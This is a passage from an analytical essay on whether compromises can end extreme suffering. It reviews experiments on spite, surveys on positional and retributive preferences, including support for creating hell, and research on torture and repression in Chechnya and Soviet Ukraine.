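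Across all the studies that Karakostas and colleagues pooled, people caused harm in 34 per cent of cases when it was free and 28 per cent when it cost something. In the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, a cost reduced the frequency of harm by about 6 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between the experiments, but there was no clear effect in the full set of studies. This comparison is crude because it treats a price of one penny the same as a price of 25 pence.

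In nearly all of these experiments, the person doing the harm loses less than the victim, even when destroying a pound costs 25 pence. Jeon and Mago mention one exception, a study by Müller and colleagues in which the destroyer lost as much as each other member of the group. There was almost no destruction in that study, but the game also presented the money as the group's common property, so the price may not have been the reason.

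The experiments therefore lack the evidence most needed to judge a bargain, because a game that charges 25 pence can't show how much more people would pay to harm others. If almost everyone would stop once it cost them as much as it cost the victim, a side payment should be easy to arrange. But if a few people would carry on at ten times that price, whether a compromise can rule out cruelty will depend on them.

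### Rivals and enemies

Most players in these games knew nothing about their victims. Parties to a real compromise would know who the others were, and might have good reason to hate them. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, Americans of both main parties destroyed more money when they learned the other person's politics. Chuah and colleagues (2019) studied Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia after a civil war that lasted from 1976 to 2005. Those who had experienced the conflict were more likely to destroy money, especially when it belonged to someone from the other ethnic group.

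Such hostility depends heavily on circumstances. In eastern Slovakia, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that adolescents were more than twice as likely to copy a destructive peer if the victim was Roma. When their peers were peaceful, this discrimination almost disappeared. Blackwell and Diamond (2017) found that hugging before the game stopped destruction altogether, while 22 per cent of participants who had not hugged destroyed money. Together, these studies, all cited by Jeon and Mago, make it hard to say that a fixed proportion of people are spiteful.

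Retaliation can lead to much more harm. In vendetta games, two players take turns stealing from each other, at a cost to themselves. Karakostas and colleagues found that players chose the harmful option in 60 per cent of decisions in these games, the highest rate of any type of game they examined. A compromise that ended a feud might remove much of the demand for harm that the feud had created, but both sides would have to agree to it while they still wanted revenge.

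People also sometimes punish those who help. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. Members can then pay to reduce each other's earnings, which lets them punish free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran such games in 16 cities. In some places people punished generous contributors as much as stingy ones, while in others they punished almost only the stingy. They called the punishment of generous people "antisocial punishment" and found that it was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

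The motive is again hard to identify. Bauer and colleagues point out that some punishers in that study acted first against people they expected to punish them. Karakostas and colleagues left out experiments with only one round of punishment, because a player may punish even a fairly generous person hoping for a still larger contribution. Whatever the motive, antisocial punishment would make it harder to fund an end to extreme suffering. Generous contributors would have to put up with free riders and might also face attacks from them.

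### From money to pain

Losing €5 hardly counts as suffering, and someone who would take it from a stranger for fun might be horrified by the idea of torturing them. Bauer and colleagues found a little evidence that people hold back when the harm seems worse. They let the students destroy a donation to the students' own university, which the researchers regard as a more extreme form of destructiveness. Between 0.4 and 2 per cent did so, depending on the conditions.

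Psychologists have studied cruelty more directly. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked people to choose between killing insects and other unpleasant tasks. Those who scored highly on sadism questionnaires were more likely to choose the killing. In a second experiment, participants could hurt an innocent opponent with blasts of noise. When this was easy, people with several kinds of unpleasant personality did it. When they first had to do a tedious task to earn the chance, only the sadists did so. A little tedious work therefore deterred people who were merely callous, but not people who enjoyed hurting others.

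Most people seem to dislike causing pain. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett and colleagues (2014) had volunteers trade off money against painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. Most gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. They also demanded more money to allow extra shocks to the stranger than to take extra shocks themselves.

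This suggests that many ordinary people would contribute something to prevent pain, which is good for the bargain. But it doesn't show that sadists are rare, because the volunteers always had to choose between more money and less pain. A person who didn't care about the stranger and a person who enjoyed the stranger's pain would both have taken the money. The experimenters would have had to charge people for giving shocks to tell the two apart.

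We can't infer from these experiments how many people would want someone to suffer extremely, because the shocks and noise blasts were brief and the victims were strangers against whom nobody had a grievance. Probably far fewer people would pay to put a stranger in agony than would pay to destroy €5 of a stranger's money. We can't assume the same about hated enemies or people believed to be guilty of terrible crimes.

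### Who would need paying?

Most people who cause harm in these games act from fear or grievance, and would not need a payment to stop wanting others to suffer. Those who are afraid need security, and those with a grievance may accept a fairer division. A working compromise ought to provide both. The rest harm people who have done nothing to them and pose no threat. Their share was 0 to 4 per cent in games where people decided alone and had to pay to cause harm. It rose to about 11 per cent when causing harm was free, and to 13 per cent when a group gave people cover. Kessler and colleagues found the highest share, 15.5 per cent, so a reasonable range for small harms to strangers is 0 to 15 per cent.

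The game with the Slovak students shows roughly how large a side payment would have to be. A student who spends 50 cents to destroy €5 must value the victim's loss at 50 cents or more. Suppose the student values it at €2. Destroying the money then leaves the student €1.50 better off, so any payment above €1.50 should be enough to prevent it. The victim would pay almost €5, so a deal is possible unless the student values the loss at more than €5.50, eleven times the price of causing it. The victims in these games had no way to make such an offer, so nobody knows how many of the 4 per cent would have accepted.

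Suppose that 4 per cent of people are spiteful, that they own 4 per cent of the world's resources, and that harming others is worth 15 per cent of what they own to them. That is roughly the proportion that players at Warwick spent on burning at the highest price. Everyone else could match this value by giving up a little over 0.6 per cent of their own resources. Even if the spiteful valued harm as much as everything they owned, the others would have to give up about 4 per cent. At these rates a side payment looks affordable, provided that power is spread widely and the spiteful want something else that the others can give them.

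If one person chosen at random ruled the world, there would be a 4 per cent chance that the ruler was spiteful, and nobody else would have much to offer a spiteful ruler in return for not causing harm. If a hundred people chosen at random shared power equally, the chance that at least one was spiteful would be more than 98 per cent. But each person would control only a hundredth of the resources, so the others could usually offer a spiteful person enough not to cause harm. This would not work on someone who valued cruelty above any possible payment, and people who fight their way to power may be more likely to be like that than people picked at random.

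## What if a party cares about being ahead?

Many people who don't want to hurt anyone still want to have more than those around them. Economists call this a positional preference. Someone with a strong positional preference may turn down a deal that would benefit them because it would benefit the other side more.

The economist Fred Hirsch popularized the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which is about goods whose value depends on how much of them other people have. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. In Harvard Magazine, the economist Sara Solnick gives the newer example of cosmetic surgery. If people want to be better-looking than others, anyone who has surgery raises the standard for everyone else.

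Frank (2005) suggests that evolution favoured people who cared about their relative position, because even in the worst famines of early human societies there was some food, and it went to those who had more than their neighbours. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that competition for position imposes large economic costs on other people, as well as hurting their feelings. He proposes a remedy modelled on government charges on polluters.

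### How many people would rather be ahead?

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people to choose between a world where they have more than others and one where everyone has more but they have less than others. In the best-known version, they could earn $50,000 while others earn $25,000, or $100,000 while others earn $200,000. A reader's comment on the blog Overcoming Bias gives results, apparently from the same researchers' 2005 survey, in which 33 per cent chose the $50,000 and so would have given up half their possible income to be ahead.

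Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Of these, 32.8 per cent would rather earn €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 than earn €4,000 while others earned €6,000. They would give up €1,000 for others to have €4,000 less, which implies that they valued each euro others went without at an average of at least 25 cents. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose this way, which suggests that they did want to be ahead.

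Some people who choose the lower income may dislike inequality rather than want to be ahead. To separate these motives, Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, offered 1,119 Americans a third option, a world in which everyone earned the same. In one version, they could earn $2,000 a month while others earned $2,300, or $1,700 while others earned $1,400, or $1,700 like everyone else. Across all versions, 42.5 per cent chose to be ahead, 25 per cent chose equality and 32 per cent chose the highest income. Those who chose to be ahead would have earned the same in the equal world, so they preferred others to be poorer even though it gained them no money.

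Half of Mageli's participants chose for an imaginary grandchild. In that group, 46 per cent preferred being ahead, compared with 39 per cent of those choosing for themselves, perhaps because people find envy less embarrassing when they are choosing for someone else.

Greater wealth might make the problem worse. When Mageli quadrupled all the incomes, the share of people who chose to be ahead rose from about 40 to 45 per cent. In the figures on Overcoming Bias, it rose from 33 to 48 per cent with incomes four times as high. Mageli found no such rise for the size of people's homes, and a fall for test scores, so we can't assume that rich people care more about position in everything. But Forethought expects people to agree less about what they want once they have plenty of the things that serve almost any goal, such as health and wealth. The wish to be ahead, which growth can't satisfy for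 everyone, could be one of the wants that remain.

The survey results on pain are more encouraging. Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, found that people cared more about being ahead in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad things, such as unpleasant dental procedures. Health and safety were among the areas where people cared least about being ahead, according to an extract in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*. In Germany, only 16.4 per cent of respondents would take on more debt if others owed even more. All these choices were hypothetical, though.

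### What envy adds to the price

Suppose that A uses a painful process and B wants it to stop. Stopping costs A an amount c, and it is worth h to B, who pays A a price t. A's net gain is t − c, and B's is h − t. If A is envious, we can subtract k_A times B's net gain from A's own, where k_A measures how much A minds. A will agree only if t − c is at least k_A(h − t), so the lowest price A will accept is:

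(c + k_A·h) / (1 + k_A)

Let c be 1 and h be 100. If A doesn't mind B's gain, k_A is zero and A will accept any price above 1. If k_A is 0.05, A minds a gain of 20 to B as much as a loss of 1, and the lowest price is about 5.7. A buyer with only 5 to spend then can't get a deal, even though 5 is five times A's cost. If k_A is 0.25, the lowest value that the positional choice in the German survey implies, the lowest price is almost 21.

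In effect, A asks for enough to cover its loss plus a fixed share of the deal's total gain, which at 0.05 is about a twentieth. So the more B cares about suffering, the more an envious A will demand for ending it. If B cared ten times as much, so that h was 1,000, the least A would accept would rise from 5.7 to about 49, although A would still lose only 1 by stopping.

Envy also raises the price when B can afford to pay. In the earlier example of a minority paying a majority to switch to a painless process, Nash's solution gave a price of 4.9. If the majority had a k_A of 0.25, the price would be about 5.5, more than half of the minority's 10 units.

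B may be envious too. If B subtracts k_B times A's net gain, the highest price B will pay is (h + k_B·c)/(1 + k_B). If h is greater than c and B can pay any amount, some price leaves both better off exactly when k_A times k_B is below 1. If k_A and k_B are both 1, each party cares only about the difference between their net gains, so any deal that makes one better off makes the other worse off.

Two well-known economic models suggest that envy rarely reaches this point. In David Levine's 1998 model of altruism and spite, people can value someone else's gain positively or negatively, but always give it less weight than their own. The product is then below 1, and only a shortage of money can prevent a deal. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of fairness, people dislike being ahead as well as being behind, though no more strongly, so a seller far richer than the buyer would welcome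 the buyer's gain and charge less.

Goodwill has just as large an effect as envy. If A gave B's gain of 100 a positive weight of only 1 per cent, A would stop the process without compensation, because 1 per cent of 100 covers A's loss. When a concession matters far more to one side than to the other, the compensation required depends heavily on whether the two sides like each other.

What A envies also matters. The formula assumes that A resents B's satisfaction at the end of the suffering, but the surveys covered things like income. If A compared only possessions, the payment would please A both by making A richer and by making B poorer. With a k_A of 0.05, A would accept about 0.95, slightly less than A loses by stopping. Ordinary envy of wealth therefore makes A more willing to accept this bargain. The higher payments apply when A resents B getting what B wants, as political enemies sometimes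 do.

### Rival states

Solnick and Hemenway's participants cared more about being ahead in public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than in private ones. Whole communities can care about being ahead too, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether states do. Realists think that each state must worry about its partners growing stronger, because there is no government above states to protect them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco criticised scholars who thought that international institutions could largely overcome this problem. He argued that a state will refuse even a very profitable agreement if it expects its partner to gain more.

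Grieco expressed this with a formula that takes a state's own gain and subtracts k times the gap between the two states' gains. Lieshout (1992) showed in *Neo-institutional realism* that this formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's argument suggests. Suppose a state would gain 25 from an agreement and its partner would gain 60. With a k of 0.7, the state subtracts 0.7 times 35 from its 25 and is left with 0.5. Because the result is positive, the state should sign, even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

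Subtracting 0.7 times the gap has the same effect as subtracting about 0.41 times the partner's gain. The multiplier on the partner's gain stays below 1 however large k is in Grieco's formula, so two states that could pay each other freely would always find a deal. If both had a k of 0.7, and a concession lost one of them 1 and gained the other 100, they could agree on any payment between about 30 and 71. If neither cared about relative gains, the minimum payment would be about 1.

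Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without an agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Similarly, a party will accept a bargain over suffering that benefits the other side more if the alternative is a ruinous war.

Robert Powell thought the debate confused causes with effects. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, explains his view that states care about relative gains as much as their security requires. On this view, how much they care needs explaining and can change. The post itself goes further, arguing that when two states divide something valuable, such as territory, a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. In our bargain, that is true of what one side gives the other in exchange for ending the painful process,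 but not of ending the process itself, which matters far more to one side than to the other.

If states care about relative gains because they are afraid, the seller in this bargain has little reason to refuse. The buyer gets an end to suffering, which it can't use as a weapon, and gives up resources that it might have used as one. The buyer has more to fear, because it is giving resources to a possible enemy. Suffering reducers who expect a later struggle for control might reasonably keep their resources, even if the seller asks for little. A guarantee of security could therefore help secure the bargain more than offering the seller more resources, much as players in the laboratory games stopped attacking when they could protect themselves.

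### Does it help to have more parties?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that pursuing relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more states. If state A has many rivals, a deal with one may leave it slightly behind that rival but ahead of all the rest.

In our example, suppose A compares itself with the average of ten other parties, and only one of them, B, cares about the suffering. B's gain then raises the average only a tenth as much, so A's lowest price falls from 5.7 to about 1.5, which a buyer with 5 to spend can easily afford.

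In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. Snidal replied with a further proof that didn't depend on the disputed assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher argued that states compare percentage gains, and that the number of states now grows because existing ones break up. A gain of 10 adds only a tenth to the holdings of a state with 100, but it doubles those of a fragment with 10. Mosher showed that, on these assumptions, concern about relative gains can continue to obstruct cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases.

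Bargaining about suffering adds a further complication, because many parties may want the suffering to end. If all ten others valued that at 100, the average would rise by almost the full amount, and A's lowest price would go back up to about 6. But the ten could split that price and pay 0.6 each. Having more parties would still help, because more of them could share the payment, provided that they could stop each other from free riding.

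Snidal's result therefore makes ordinary rivalry much less of a problem for the argument, as long as power is spread among many parties. It doesn't help if two superpowers divide the future between them, which is also when each has the most reason to fear the other.

### Keeping the victims down

So far A has envied the buyer, but a party may instead want the victims to stay below it, as the higher groups in a caste system or a slave society often do. Their standing depends on having someone below them, so they lose some of it whenever those people rise.

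If A cares about being ahead of the victims, their gain adds to what A loses by conceding. Suppose that ending the process benefits the victims by 100, and that A loses 0.05 for each unit they gain. A's total loss rises from 1 to 6, even if A feels no envy towards B. With ten times as many victims, it rises to 51. A deal is possible only if B cares more about helping the victims than A cares about keeping them down. Adding more parties to the bargaining doesn't reduce A's loss, because A is comparing itself with people who aren't taking part.

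Unlike a sadist, a party like this has no interest in pain for its own sake. It might accept enough money to stay ahead in some other way. It might also agree to end the agony and keep the hierarchy, since people who are free from pain can still be poor and powerless. The finding that health and safety are among the least positional matters supports this hope somewhat. So does Solnick's later research, which the University of Vermont summarizes as showing that people want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Someone who wants to be just ahead doesn't need anyone to be in agony. Such a bargain could remove much of the worst suffering with only small concessions, but it would leave the victims subordinate.

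It would fail where cruelty is part of the privilege. If a master's standing depends partly on being free to beat his slaves, he can't give up the beatings and keep all of his standing. People who own no slaves may also value belonging to the group that nobody is allowed to beat, and the buyer would have to compensate them as well as the masters if they could block the deal.

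## What if suffering is thought to be deserved?

A slaveholder who wants to stay above his slaves might settle for some other mark of rank. Someone who believes that murderers ought to suffer is harder to satisfy, because they hold a retributive value, the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Immanuel Kant, for example, wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. The execution would not protect the society, which would no longer exist, but Kant thought justice required it.

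Painless substitutes can satisfy people who eat meat, but a retributivist sees the pain as an essential part of the punishment, so preventing it takes away something they value. Better technology doesn't reduce that loss, and it may make punishment easier to inflict.

David Althaus, who has written about the long-term dangers of fanaticism, thinks nature lovers might let others remove the suffering of wild animals if the ecosystem survived. He expects no such flexibility from fanatics who think creating suffering is morally desirable. But someone can value punishment and still be willing to give it up in exchange for something else, so refusing to trade at all is a separate obstacle.

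### A survey about hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay whose authors include Althaus and Clare Harris, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The analysis covers only the 1,084 respondents whose answers met the survey's standards for care. They rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

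Two further questions checked whether people meant their answers. One asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "millions of years" and "forever". The other asked what percentage of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The main results count only respondents who agreed with a statement, chose "forever", and answered at least 1 per cent, which is more than 80 million people.

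| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of respondents thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 per cent or more. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so these attitudes don't seem to depend on believing in hell.

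People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a sadism questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The questionnaire didn't ask whether anyone deserves to suffer, so the correlation isn't built into the questions. Wanting to create hell also correlated with several signs of fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37, and most strongly with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest. Differences in sadism account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in answers about hell, so many people who would create it probably aren't sadists and would do it because they think it right.

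The essay warns against taking the figures too literally. Answers to abstract hypothetical questions are unreliable, and people rushing through a paid survey may only have been expressing disapproval of evil. Translation may also have changed the statements' meaning. The samples were unrepresentative. On one recruitment site, 39 per cent of the American respondents called themselves atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent on another.

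Many people also contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent also said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

### What happened to the other two thirds?

The survey excluded 65 per cent of participants, including 87 per cent of those in Pakistan. Some had failed an attention check, admitted to answering dishonestly or given an impossible age. Others had given percentages that didn't add up. For example, someone might have said that 80 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives and 50 per cent deserve unbearable pain forever.

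Although many respondents were careless, random answers would be unlikely to produce this result. Someone clicking at random would have a three in seven chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a one in eleven chance of choosing "forever", and would almost certainly put the share of humanity above 1 per cent. Only about 4 per cent of such people would meet all three conditions. People who always chose the last option would be a greater problem, but the rule about percentages should have removed most of them. The essay reports similar results under looser and stricter rules, although a stricter sample of 748 people was slightly less retributive.

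Random clicking casts doubt on the answers to single questions. If everyone clicked at random, 43 per cent would agree with the statement about hell, not far below the 51 to 57 per cent who agreed in the four countries outside the West. In the US and UK, only 18 to 20 per cent agreed.

The exclusions also make it hard to draw conclusions about whole countries. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of participants passed, and 10.5 per cent of those held these views, which is about 1.4 per cent of everyone who took part. Across all six countries, if nobody among the excluded held these views, the true share of participants would be between 4 and 9 per cent. The excluded may well have held them as often as the rest, but we can't tell from the survey. Comparisons between countries are weaker still, because the share who passed varied. With about 180 people per country on average, chance alone could move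 a figure of 12 per cent by about 5 points either way.

For a bargain, the most important missing fact is how much these respondents would give up to create hell. They didn't have to give up anything, so we don't know whether they would have given up a year's income or nothing. The essay suggests that powerful AI could one day make acting on such a preference as easy as answering a survey. That would make weak preferences more dangerous, but people with weak preferences should also accept small payments to leave others alone.

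### Punishment within limits

Most philosophers who defend retribution would reject all three statements in the survey. They usually hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, and that punishing them more than this is unjust. Many also rule out torture, even for torturers, because it degrades the person tortured. Kant thought that an island society about to disband should first execute the last murderer in its prison, but he insisted that the execution must not involve any mistreatment that would make the murderer's humanity abominable.

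Suppose a wrongdoer deserves 10 units of suffering, and suffering becomes extreme at 50. A retributivist who believes in proportionate punishment wants exactly 10, while someone with a suffering-focused view wants none. If a regime is inflicting 100, both want it to inflict far less. They still disagree about the last 10 units, but they don't need to bargain over extreme suffering because both already oppose it. Retributive values therefore threaten the argument only when they set no limit on deserved suffering, or a very high one.

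Requiring punishment to be proportionate doesn't guarantee a low limit on suffering. It's harder to agree on how much suffering murder or theft deserves than to agree that murder deserves more. Earlier legal systems burned people alive or hanged, drew and quartered them, and a judge could have called those sentences proportionate. According to the essay on fanaticism, most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and not with extreme or permanent suffering. But fanatics may condemn anyone who disagrees with them and see their enemies as beyond reform.

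Eternal punishment is especially hard to justify as proportionate. The harm someone does in a lifetime is finite, so a punishment that never ends must eventually exceed it. Defenders of hell traditionally reply that a sin against an infinitely great God is infinitely serious. Even if that is true, it does not follow that humans may carry out the sentence.

### Who gets to run hell?

Christianity and Islam have more than 4 billion followers between them, and hell is central to the scriptures of both. The Quran describes a fire that burns away the skin of unbelievers, who then receive new skin so that the pain continues. According to two sayings in one of the most authoritative Sunni collections, 100 or 1,000 people go to hell for every one in paradise. Thomas Aquinas wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", though he explained that they would rejoice in God's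 justice and their own escape, not in the pain itself. A theologian quoted in Earls (2021) expects belief in hell to last among Christians because it is tied to their beliefs about God's justice, sin and forgiveness.

Many believers reject eternal torment, however. Christian universalists think that God will eventually save everyone, and annihilationists think that the unsaved will cease to exist. Sufism, an old tradition within Islam, puts mercy before retribution. In Buddhism and Hinduism, sinners suffer in hell only until they exhaust their bad karma, and the suffering is a natural consequence of what they did, not a punishment from a god. Judaism has no single doctrine of the afterlife, and according to the European Academy of Religion and Society's *Fire and brimstone*, hell isn't central to the religion.

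Believers also disagree about who can be saved. Christianity Today (2021) describes an American survey in which half of evangelical Protestants said theirs was the one true faith leading to eternal life in heaven, while 44 per cent said many religions could lead there. The second group was split over whether those religions included any non-Christian ones.

Even believers in eternal torment have little reason to demand it in a bargain. Both Christianity and Islam teach that judgment belongs to God alone, so most believers would regard a hell run by humans as blasphemy. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed building one. If God will punish the wicked anyway, an agreement among humans not to torture anyone does not lessen divine justice. An orthodox believer in hell can therefore sign the same agreement as an atheist without getting anything in return.

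The danger comes from people who think it is up to them to inflict the suffering. The essay speculates that some fanatics might build a hell to make scripture come true, much as Islamic State fought over the Syrian town of Dabiq partly because of a prophecy about a final battle there. An atheist who wants evil people to suffer cannot leave their punishment to God. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, has described a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he says he would never want to act on it.

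### What could the two sides trade?

Suppose two parties share control over 1,000 condemned people, and 500 chosen at random will be tortured unless the parties agree on something else. The retributive party wants to torture all 1,000, and the other wants to torture none. If they can bargain only over the number, and each cares equally about every prisoner, they won't agree to change it from 500, because any change that pleases one party displeases the other.

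Now suppose that they can also exchange resources. The retributive party values each person's torture at 3 units of resources, and the other party values preventing it at 10. If the second party gives the first 5 units for each of the 500 people, nobody is tortured and both sides gain. The retributive party gives up something it wants but gets something it wants more. When two parties directly oppose each other on one issue, they need a second issue on which to compensate the loser.

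The trade can also go the other way. If the retributive party valued each person's torture at 20 units, it could offer 15 units per person for permission to torture the remaining 500. The other party would gain by its own standards by accepting, perhaps because it could use the resources to prevent more suffering elsewhere. The outcome depends on how strongly each side feels and what resources it has to offer, and nothing in bargaining theory favours the side that wants less suffering.

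The parties may not need resources to reach a deal if the retributive party cares about some prisoners more than others. Suppose that the ten worst of 1,000 criminals account for 60 per cent of what it hopes to achieve by punishment. Torturing only those ten would give it that 60 per cent, compared with an average of 50 per cent if 500 people were chosen at random. The other party would spare 990 people instead of 500. Both parties gain because they have divided one dispute into many smaller ones, and the deal would prevent most of the suffering. But sparing the last ten would require by far the largest concessions, as would ending the painful processes that are hardest to replace.

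Shorter punishments could prevent even more suffering where the alternative is eternal. A thousand years of punishment would still be monstrous, but it would involve almost none of the suffering that "forever" would. A retributivist who mainly wants the guilty to face a terrible punishment might accept this change because they would lose very little by it, but one who wants as much deserved suffering as possible would lose almost everything. The respondents who chose "forever" could have chosen "millions of years", but the survey didn't measure how much they would mind the difference.

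Milder punishments are probably the most promising offer to ordinary retributivists, because life in prison can be severe without being constant agony. A common reason for accepting limits on punishment is that anyone might be punished, but this won't persuade people who are sure of their own innocence. Christianity Today reports a survey of 353 students at a Christian-affiliated university in which only 13 per cent thought they were more likely than not to go to hell. Those who believed in a harsher hell tended to be especially confident of avoiding it.

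A symbolic punishment might satisfy people who mainly want society to condemn what the wrongdoer did. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses condemnation, and imagined a solemn public ritual that could do this without the usual hard treatment. Public disgrace or permanent exile might work too. Aquinas's explanation also leaves some room for this, since he says the saints rejoice in justice and not in pain for its own sake. But for strict retributivists, condemnation without suffering isn't justice. A lifelike simulation of a wrongdoer in agony, which nobody actually feels, would satisfy them only if they didn't know it was fake, and a bargain that relied on deceiving them could collapse when they found out.

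The remaining option is to offer concessions on other matters, such as land, self-government or public recognition of a religion. Suppose that people who want to create hell own 20 per cent of the world's resources, and that they value creating it as much as a tenth of what they own. Everyone else could offer them something of equal value by giving up 2.5 per cent of their own resources. If the people who want hell valued it as much as everything they owned, everyone else would have to give up 25 per cent. That is much more than the roughly 4 per cent in the earlier calculation about spiteful people, because these views appear to be more common than unprovoked spite.

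The essay on fanaticism gives reasons to doubt that such deals would work with fanatics. No society could satisfy both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate, so there is no equivalent of the staple with room for a paperclip. Fanatics' promises may also be less credible than their threats. If someone thinks you are evil and deserve to suffer, it is easier to believe that they will hurt you than that they will keep an agreement to spare you. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after the two signed a non-aggression pact.

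A large majority could forbid what such people want instead of bargaining with them. The essay suggests that a future constitution should ban anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. The majority would need enough power to enforce the ban everywhere. If fanatics held even 1 per cent of the accessible universe and could defend it with few resources, everyone else might need their consent to stop them. The essay warns that this could be enough to cause astronomical suffering.

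## When does cruelty serve its users?

A fanatic who wants to create hell values the suffering itself, but a secret policeman usually inflicts suffering to get something else, such as a name, a signed confession or a quiet town. This instrumental cruelty should be the easiest kind of deliberate suffering to bargain away, because someone who can get the same result without hurting anyone loses nothing by switching.

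Cruelty is also very common. According to Sullivan (2014), about 80 per cent of states faced allegations of torture in an average year between 1981 and 2010. Very different governments evidently think they gain from it. They may hope to frighten the population, stop their own side from deserting, or make prisoners talk. Cruelty can also tie the people who commit it to the regime that ordered it.

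### Frightening a population

Stathis Kalyvas, a political scientist who studies civil wars, distinguishes selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets a whole group or place. A threat makes people obey only if obedience keeps them safe. Suppose soldiers kill half of the villagers who help rebels and nobody else. Anyone can stay safe by refusing to help. If the soldiers instead kill one villager in ten at random, refusing offers no protection, and joining the rebels may be safer than staying home.

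Selective violence requires knowing who did what. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, gives the example of an army that lacks this knowledge, so that only one in four of its bullets hit the right people, compared with three in four of the rebels'. The army must fire three times as many bullets to keep the losses equal. To hit 30 opponents, it would fire 120 bullets, and 90 of them might strike bystanders. The rebels would fire 40, of which 10 would miss their targets.

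Most scholars have concluded that indiscriminate violence backfires. Kalyvas's review cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which it provoked more attacks. But Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, points out that such evidence usually lacks a comparison. For example, after German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in 1941, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74, but nobody knows what the number would have been if they had spared the village.

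Lyall compared shelled villages with similar unshelled ones in Chechnya, where Russian artillery fired on villages between 2000 and 2005. One base, which did most of the shelling, followed a doctrine of firing at random times whether or not there was a sign of the enemy. Soldiers at the other base often fired because they were drunk. For each of 159 strikes, Lyall matched the village hit with a similar one that was not shelled over the same period, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. He attributes the difference, a reduction of about 24 per cent, to the shelling.

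He estimates that this prevented about 81 attacks and saved about 71 soldiers and allied militiamen, though the true figure could be from 25 to 120. The shells killed at least 265 people, but a commander who counted only his own men would have considered the shelling a success.

A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the shelling was random. Ninety days is also a short time to judge a policy of terror, since people may wait years for a chance to take revenge. Still, Lyall's results show that such cruelty does not always backfire.

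Zhukov tries to reconcile the conflicting findings. He argues that moderate repression makes rebellion worse, because it angers people without crippling the rebels, while extreme repression kills or captures rebels faster than they can recruit. He supports this with records of more than 35,000 acts of government violence in Chechnya and with data on conflicts in 71 countries. The level at which repression starts to work varies, and many governments can't or won't reach it. Experience may therefore not teach rulers to be gentler, because a ruler whose repression is failing may conclude that he needs more of it.

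### Fear that has to continue

The longest record of how terror affects loyalty comes from Ukraine, where more than three million people starved between 1932 and 1934. Historians disagree about whether Stalin meant to kill them. But when the harvest failed, Soviet officials confiscated food and stopped villagers from leaving to look for more, and survivors blamed Moscow.

In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) compared 386 districts over the following eight decades. Districts where many people starved might already have differed politically from the rest, so the researchers used the part of the death toll that unusual weather in 1931 and 1932 could explain. They measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much districts ordinarily differ.

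| Period | Moscow's power to punish | Effect of doubling the famine death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Mostly weak, under German occupation | Opposition to Soviet partisans up by 0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Strong | Votes against Soviet candidates down by 0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Mostly weak | Anti-Soviet protests up by 0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Weak | Votes against pro-Russian parties up by 0.36 |

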